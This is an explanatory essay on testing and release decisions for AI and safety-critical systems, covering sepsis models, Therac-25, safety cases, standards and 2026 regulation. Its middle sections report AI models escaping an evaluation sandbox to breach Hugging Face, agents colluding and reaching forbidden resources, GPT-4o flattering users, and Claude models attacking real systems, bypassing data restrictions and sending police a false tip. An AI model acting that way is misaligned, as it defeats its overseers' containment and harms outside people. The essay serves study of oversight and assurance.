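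The model's performance also varies between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies covering more than 920,000 cases and found an average of 0.65. Chance explained almost none of the variation between the results, so the average is a poor guide to any single hospital.

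Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. This time the outside results were close to the developer's or better:

| | Epic's own result | Outside results |
|---|---|---|
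| First version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.63 at Michigan; 0.65 on average in three studies |
| Second version | 0.83 to 0.86 | 0.82 to 0.92 in four health systems |

Even the better model needs local testing. One health system had to set its alert threshold at a score of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while another had to set it at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected. At these settings, only 13% to 26% of alerts were correct. Wong and colleagues note that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

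### A harm nobody measured

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday the 25th, saw by Sunday that something was wrong and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested a model before releasing it. The model did well on prepared questions, including most of those about its behaviour, and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of real users. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests, even though OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged it.

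More tests of the same kind would probably not have helped. The trial relied on signals such as approval ratings and usage, and flattery can improve both. A larger trial would have estimated users' approval more precisely without showing whether the advice was good for them. The update had also used approval ratings as a reward in training, so the trial had the same bias as the training it was supposed to check.

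OpenAI had tested many of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Separate tests could not have revealed this interaction, although testing the combined model for sycophancy might have.

### Warnings against good scores

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

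A rough calculation shows how much weight such an impression can deserve. Suppose 1 in 20 updates has a serious flaw in its behaviour, and testers feel uneasy about half of the flawed updates and a tenth of the good ones. When they feel uneasy, the chance of a flaw rises from 5% to 21%:

0.05 × 0.5 / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.21

If the flaw is flattery, users may like a flawed update at least as much as a good one. Their approval is then no reason to lower the 21%, though it would be for flaws that annoy people, such as frequent wrong answers.

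A warning is much less useful if it also appears when nothing is wrong. On some days, one clinic's Therac-25 reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions, which staff attributed to doses that were too low. Operators got used to pressing a key to resume treatment. The operator at Tyler pressed it after the first error message, while her patient was trying to get up from the table.

An unjustified safety figure can also lead people to dismiss warning signs. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch. It could not reproduce the fault, but it changed the design and told hospitals that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude, or 100,000 times. That December, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn after treatment. The hospital's physicist later wrote that staff did not believe the machine could have malfunctioned after such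 an improvement. AECL also told the hospital that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although two overdoses had already occurred.

### Tests that were not contained

An AI system can cause harm while it is being tested. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations, although the company had tested and validated the isolated environment where the models ran. The models escaped through weaknesses that nobody had known about, so the earlier tests had not covered them.

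According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the evaluation also lacked protections that customers' versions have. OpenAI later found that adding the product's usual instructions and surrounding software could cut attempts to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The company's monitors were not running either. OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. The chief scientist explained that the company had underestimated the model, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

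Testing with reduced safeguards makes containment more important, and how much containment is enough depends on abilities the test has not yet measured. The difficulty of the tasks added to the risk. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Instead of giving up, many agents looked for answers in places they weren't allowed to enter.

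The evaluation is also a less reliable measurement because the agents' runs were not independent tests. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they shared discoveries.

OpenAI had warnings in this case too. In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security alert followed on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July, the security team repaired the affected system and allowed testing to resume, but the leaders of the repair did not know how significant the agents' communication was. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not connect the activity to Hugging Face until 20 July, and that Hugging Face's chief executive praised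 OpenAI's help with the investigation.

OpenAI reports that Irregular, an outside firm that tests its models, accidentally left an evaluation connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a similar mistake in evaluations that an outside partner had built for Anthropic. Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was real, and some attacked real organisations' systems.

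Anthropic reasonably considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. However, when Anthropic edited one record to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. Mistaking reality for a test, a problem related to evaluation awareness, therefore cannot fully explain what the models did.

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported further unintended actions by its models on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder during an automated test in which it had to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates the incident to 18 July. Other Claude models exploited flaws in outside servers or got around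 restrictions on paid data.

The testers used a list of forbidden actions to try to prevent harm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the list banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. It did not ban filling in forms, so the written rules left out a situation that mattered, as in the Warsaw landing. The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

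Anthropic turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The tests are safer without the internet but less realistic. A copy of a police website can record that a model filled in a form, but testers would need another way to learn how the model behaves on sites that change or respond differently from the copy.

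### Why these cases cannot give a failure rate

Reports like these are good evidence that a certain kind of test can miss a certain kind of failure. They cannot show how often tests succeed, because people rarely investigate failures that testers prevented. The Ariane 5 board noted that design reviews on a project of that size deal with thousands of problems, and ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) mentions thousands of corrections, but only the error the reviews missed became famous. Someone who knows of ten failures after good test results cannot tell whether they came from 20 releases or 20,000.

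Many failures also go unreported. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study that found the Food and Drug Administration learned of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. The share of chatbot failures that are reported is unknown. Companies also decide much of what the public learns about incidents in their own laboratories, although METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face incident independently.

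Hindsight makes the testers' unease about GPT-4o look like a clearer warning than it was. OpenAI has not said how many harmless updates had also felt slightly off, so nobody can replace the invented 10% in the calculation above with a real figure. A company that stopped for every warning might prevent the next such failure, but would also delay many good updates.

The missing success rate matters for any claim of very high safety. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider a system that supposedly fails no more than once in a billion uses. Suppose the assessor is 99% sure of this claim, and that if it is wrong, the system could fail as often as once in 1,000 uses. The worst-case chance of an accident on the next use is then:

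0.99 × 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

This is 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claimed rate. Almost all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong, so proving an even lower failure rate would hardly help unless it also reduced that doubt. Bishop and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators study how often safety claims have been wrong, and how badly.

Such a study would have to choose its releases before anyone knew how they turned out, and follow the successes as carefully as the failures. The 3/n rule applies to claims as well as tests, so showing that fewer than 1% of a developer's safety claims are wrong would require about 300 claims that all held up. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and at that pace 300 updates would take 60 years.

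## How the evidence is combined into a release decision

It will be some time before anyone knows how often developers' safety claims are wrong, so each release decision has to rest on evidence about that system. This evidence may include a series of tests that found no failures, a proof about some of the code, an audit and concerns from a few testers. A regulator can turn it into a decision by prescribing tests with pass marks, or the developer can write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

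### Pass marks and safety cases

The 150-hour engine test is a prescribed test with a pass mark. For the email agent, the equivalent might be to run 30,000 tasks, drawn at random from a stated mix, with no unauthorised actions. Everyone knows the standard beforehand, competing developers face the same one, and an inspector can check the result without following a long argument. The developer also can't change the pass mark after seeing the result.

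A prescribed test covers only the failures its designers thought of. OpenAI's GPT-4o update did well on the tests required for release, but none of them measured flattery. Tests also become outdated. The engine test did so over about sixty years as engines changed, but a set of tasks for AI agents can become too easy within months, and developers can train their models to pass it.

Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to the most capable models and proposes that developers be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The developer then has to look for dangers that no regulator has listed.

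A safety case can be biased because its author usually wants to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service must be safe.

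A safety case can include prescribed tests as part of its evidence. It then also has to explain why passing them matters.

### A safety case for the email agent

The main claim is that the agent takes an unauthorised action in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, over the next million tasks in English-speaking office workers' inboxes. Deliberate attacks need a separate case. The claim about ordinary use depends on five sub-claims:

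| Sub-claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent meets the target on tasks like those in the test | 33,000 random tasks without a failure | The clean run was luck | 5% |
| The test tasks resemble what users will bring | Logs from a trial with a random 1% of users | New customers use the agent differently | 5% |
| The agent behaves the same in tests and in use | The same tasks with and without signs of a test | The agent suspected a test both times | 5% |
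| The grader notices unauthorised actions | It caught all 100 planted mistakes | Real mistakes are harder to spot | 3% |
| The released agent is the tested one | Matching parameters, instructions and tools | Someone later changes a connected tool | 2% |

The first doubt comes from the conservative Bayesian calculation, assuming an assessor who began with 50% confidence that the agent fails in at most 1 in 100,000 tasks. The other four doubts are invented judgements.

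If any sub-claim is false, the argument no longer supports the main claim, though the agent may still meet its target. In the worst case the doubts never overlap. They then add up to 20%, and the assessor can be only 80% confident that the argument is sound. If the doubts are independent, she multiplies:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98 ≈ 0.82

She could reach 95% only if the smaller doubts never came true unless the largest did too, and she has no reason to expect that.

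More testing helps very little here. Raising the number of clean tasks from 33,000 to 51,000 would cut the first doubt from 5% to 1%, but worst-case confidence would rise only from 80% to 84%. Even unlimited clean tasks could not raise it past 85%, because the other four doubts would remain. Worst-case confidence would reach 95% only if the five doubts averaged 1%. The developer can reduce the first doubt to 1% with an extra day of testing. For the second and third, she needs different evidence, such as a longer trial or a way to measure what the agent believes about its situation.

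Doubt about the argument also raises the number of failures to expect. Suppose the agent fails once in 10,000 tasks if the argument is sound, and could fail once in 1,000 if it isn't. The average is:

0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.00028

That comes to 280 unauthorised actions in a million tasks, where the target allows 100.

The developer can add a second argument that doesn't depend on the tests by having people check 5,000 tasks chosen at random from the first 50,000 in real use. If the agent fails once in 1,000 tasks, the checkers have a 99% chance of seeing at least one failure, provided they recognise it. The agent would by then have taken about 50 unauthorised actions, and the developer could withdraw it before it took the other 950 expected over a million tasks. An assessor might therefore accept 80% confidence for the first 50,000 tasks but not for the full million.

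A written case also gives people a place to record warnings. When testers feel that a model is slightly off, the developer can list their unease as a reason a sub-claim might be wrong, and someone then has to respond to it.

### What technical standards ask for

IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronics, sets numerical targets. Engineers analyse the risk and assign each safety function to one of four levels:

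| Level | Failures per demand, for functions used rarely | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in constant use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

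Engineers can calculate these rates for hardware that breaks at random. For design faults in software, the standard instead recommends development techniques, more strictly at higher levels, and an assessor judges whether the programmers applied them well. It suggests operating hours for software already proven in use, but otherwise gives no number of tests that would show a program meets its target. It offers little guidance on learned systems. In its 2010 edition, one of the few mentions of AI is a recommendation against using it to correct faults at levels 2 to 4.

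UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires a safety case and lists many topics it must address. It also requires an independent assessment, and measurements taken while the product is in use that would reveal whether a claim in the case is false. For example, if a developer argues that a car detects pedestrians at 60 metres, she should record how often it detects them only at a shorter distance. The standard does not set a required number of test miles or an acceptable crash rate. Instead, the developer proposes an acceptable level of risk and has to defend it.

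ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It has engineers derive requirements for the machine-learning component, its training data and its tests from the safety requirements for the whole vehicle. They then have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The vehicle's requirements can include numerical targets, but the document sets no general failure rate for machine-learning components.

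The US Department of Defense took a different approach in its 2025 guidebook, which advises test teams on how to work and leaves each system's own requirements to set how good it must be. The guidebook treats comprehensive testing as no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because developers change the systems so quickly. Test teams therefore cannot easily generalise from particular tests to the decision they have to support. The guidebook recommends involving testers from the start of development, using formal methods alongside physical tests, and checking that each requirement is testable in practice as well as in principle.

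The standard with the firmest numbers is thus the least suited to learned systems, and the newer documents mostly call for an argument. This is reasonable given the lack of physical laws, but it shifts much of the difficulty to whoever has to judge the argument.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI now wants safety cases even before it considers releasing a model. On 28 September 2026 it published guidelines for frontier reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and graders reward the results. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

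According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* in the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, the case has to cover three kinds of protection. For training, people and programs review the data, repair tasks that reward cheating, and track whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. For containment, teams keep attacking the closed environment to find weaknesses, and the company stores every agent's records so that nobody can alter them. For monitoring, the system should catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour, and training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

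Another staff member then looks for holes in the case and writes a dissent, which includes a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run answers for the safety case in performance reviews. Auditors should get enough access to check the argument, and the company needs a plan for pausing every affected run if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument.

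Several of these rules address known weaknesses of safety cases. The dissent gives somebody a reason to look for errors, and a reviewer's veto is harder to override than an objection. If three reviewers each have a 50% chance of noticing a flaw and judge independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one will notice it. Reviewers who read the same document and work for the same company will probably do worse.

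The automatic pause might not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, because on-call staff responded to the alert and let the evaluation continue. The rule about new problems might have helped more, since agents reaching the internet without permission would have contradicted any case based on containment. The guidelines also leave reviewers to decide how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines when it published them.

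### Other developers' frameworks

Developers' general safety policies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies under which developers test for a model's full abilities before and after release, and halt development or deployment if their protections are insufficient. An ability threshold determines when stronger protections are needed, but it doesn't set how often those protections may fail.

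Anthropic's 2025 policy, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), called for something close to a safety case, an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from models that pursue the wrong goals and explaining how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust would hear about high-risk cases. Google DeepMind assigned such reviews to internal safety councils, and OpenAI assigned them to an advisory group that reports to its leaders and a board committee. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic gave a risk rating of "low" without a probability.

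These policies keep changing. In May 2026 OpenAI added a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It applies to models released outside the company and, for some risks, to models used inside it. In August the company acknowledged that its main safety rulebook was out of date and began rewriting it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Companies need to update these policies as they become outdated, but their power to rewrite them limits the assurance outsiders can take from them.

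### What governments require

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' abilities in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and under its own terms the order cannot be read as a licensing requirement.

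The 30-day period limits the government's access but sets no minimum amount of testing. A team running a million tasks a day could complete 30 million in that time, enough to bound a failure rate at 1 in 10 million. The period may still be too short to find hidden abilities, as the early testing of GPT-4 suggests. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists a short review among the possible gaps in the order, along with narrow criteria and developers who decline to take part. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that when the administration finalised its cybersecurity tests in August, an official did not immediately disclose the measures or how the government would report results.

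California's law, SB 53, relies on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, explains that making rules too early may lock in ineffective practices, while waiting too long may leave people exposed. The law therefore lets companies design their own practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies a role in checking it. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws. Details of the New York law below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those of the Illinois audits from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

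| Rule | Status | Main demands | Who decides what is safe enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | Government access for up to 30 days | The developer, after the government's tests |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, as a way to show compliance with the AI Act | Risk tiers, evaluations, and a report to the EU's AI Office | The developer, subject to the AI Office's powers |
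| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days | The developer |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | A published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | The developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | The developer, with an auditor checking |

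None of these rules sets an amount of testing or an acceptable failure rate. The European Union's code comes closest to setting a pass mark, because it requires developers to define tiers of risk in advance and state which are acceptable. In a document based on the code and California's law, METR (2025) describes how a developer compares its assessment results with those tiers and checks whether its protections are strong enough for the measured risk. But each developer defines its own tiers, so two companies could reach different decisions from the same results.

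Britain has no law of this kind. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* warned that rapid progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that dangers now appear earlier, during development. The institute wants to develop best practice with industry that could later inform formal standards, but it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". It could hardly impose requirements on its own. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill.

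### The case for numbers and outside assessors

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in Britain's rules, including undefined risk thresholds, no independent verification of safety claims and no required safety evidence before release. The committee argues that government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. This argument is strong where a failure would harm people who never chose to use the system. A company can estimate how often its email agent fails, but it has no special authority to decide how many other people's contracts the agent may misdirect.

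*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal, would have government agencies publish a scale of hazard levels, each with required safeguards, like those that already exist for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle diseases. Examiners would work inside the developers, much as federal supervisors do at large banks. The scale would give developers a common standard, but its levels would describe danger and would not by themselves set how much testing is needed to show that a safeguard works.

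Independence matters for governments as well. Under the executive order, the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this arrangement leaves no outside expert able to catch a mistake, and proposes assessments by federally funded research centres that take no money from AI developers. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House asked officials at the US government's own testing centre to report to it informally, although the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

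Companies have started to accept outside auditors voluntarily. Six of them signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*) that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The industry may also get to write the standards, since *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the official in charge may let it set up a self-regulatory organisation.

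Auditors need access to more than the finished safety case, because otherwise they cannot find evidence that its author left out. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the company's oversight bodies by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, urges OpenAI to keep its September promise of continuing, employee-like access for independent evaluators. The three are safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, one of them a co-leader of its safety-case programme, and they fear that their dismissal could become a pretext for narrowing that access. They were parties to a dispute with OpenAI, but auditors need this access whatever the reasons for the dismissals.

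### The objection of false precision

A numerical threshold can make weak evidence look exact. Suppose a regulator required 85% confidence in the email agent's safety case. With 80% confidence, the agent would fail. If the assessor lowered her doubts about the match with real use and about behaviour in tests from 5% to 2% each, total doubt would fall from 20% to 14% and the agent would pass without any new tests. Nobody could show that 2% was wrong, and a developer eager to release would have an incentive to prefer it.

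Some engineers use a similar argument to defend aviation's lack of a failure rate for software, and the argument applies even more to frontier models. A precise limit could also lead people to focus on whatever is easy to count.

The objection is much stronger against some numbers than others. A rule could require 30,000 clean tasks, specify how the developer must draw them, and set the share of planted mistakes that the grader must catch. An inspector can check all of these by counting. They do not add up to a probability that the agent is safe, and the regulator need not claim that they do. Such minimums seem well worth having for an email agent or a driverless car, where failures are definable and fairly common. A count of clean tests would provide far less protection against hidden sabotage or help with a biological weapon, and a regulator would have to rely more on arguments about what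 the system is able to do and how it is contained.

Anyone who approves a release has judged the remaining risk small enough, whether or not they put a number on it. An assessor who writes "low" may mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million, which makes the word harder for readers to dispute than a stated figure.

### The cost of waiting

Delay also harms people if the new system is better than what they have. At the detection rates of the Swedish screening trial, a programme that screens a million women a year would detect about 360 fewer cancers at screening if it introduced AI three months later, though some of those cancers might never have caused harm.

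Concern about delay has already shaped US policy. A May draft of the executive order had a 90-day review window, which officials withdrew over fears for American competitiveness with China, according to *Trump signs AI security order requiring voluntary 30-day government review* (2026). Even the 30-day review can delay public release by more than a month. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that general release usually follows the period with trusted partners, which begins after the 30 days.

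Delaying a new model by a month leaves people with the previous one, so they lose only the difference between the two. That difference may be small for most tasks and large for a few. The parliamentary committee cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, or about £3 billion a month, but using that figure would overstate the cost of delaying one model, because it counts the gain from all AI.

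A company that waits alone can lose ground to its competitors. OpenAI has said that its own pause in training puts it at a competitive disadvantage, and it wants developers to adopt common thresholds beyond which they could not proceed without showing adequate safeguards. Its proposal does not specify the exact threshold, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). If all the developers covered by such a rule have to wait, none of them loses ground to the others by waiting.

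A rough calculation can show when more testing is worth its cost. Suppose an update to the email agent has a 5% chance of a serious flaw that would cost the developer £2 million. A week of tests would have an 80% chance of finding the flaw and would cost £50,000 in lost business. The expected benefit of testing is 0.05 × 0.8 × £2 million = £80,000, so the developer should run the tests. If they find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 1%. A second week of different tests, with the same 80% chance of finding any remaining flaw, would then have an expected benefit of only about £17,000, so the developer should release the update.

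If the flaw would also cost her users £10 million, the second week is worth about £100,000, twice what it costs her. She should now wait, unless the delay would cost the users more than another £50,000. If she counts only her own losses, she will release a week too early. A regulator who considers the harm from the flaw but ignores the cost of delay may make everyone wait too long.
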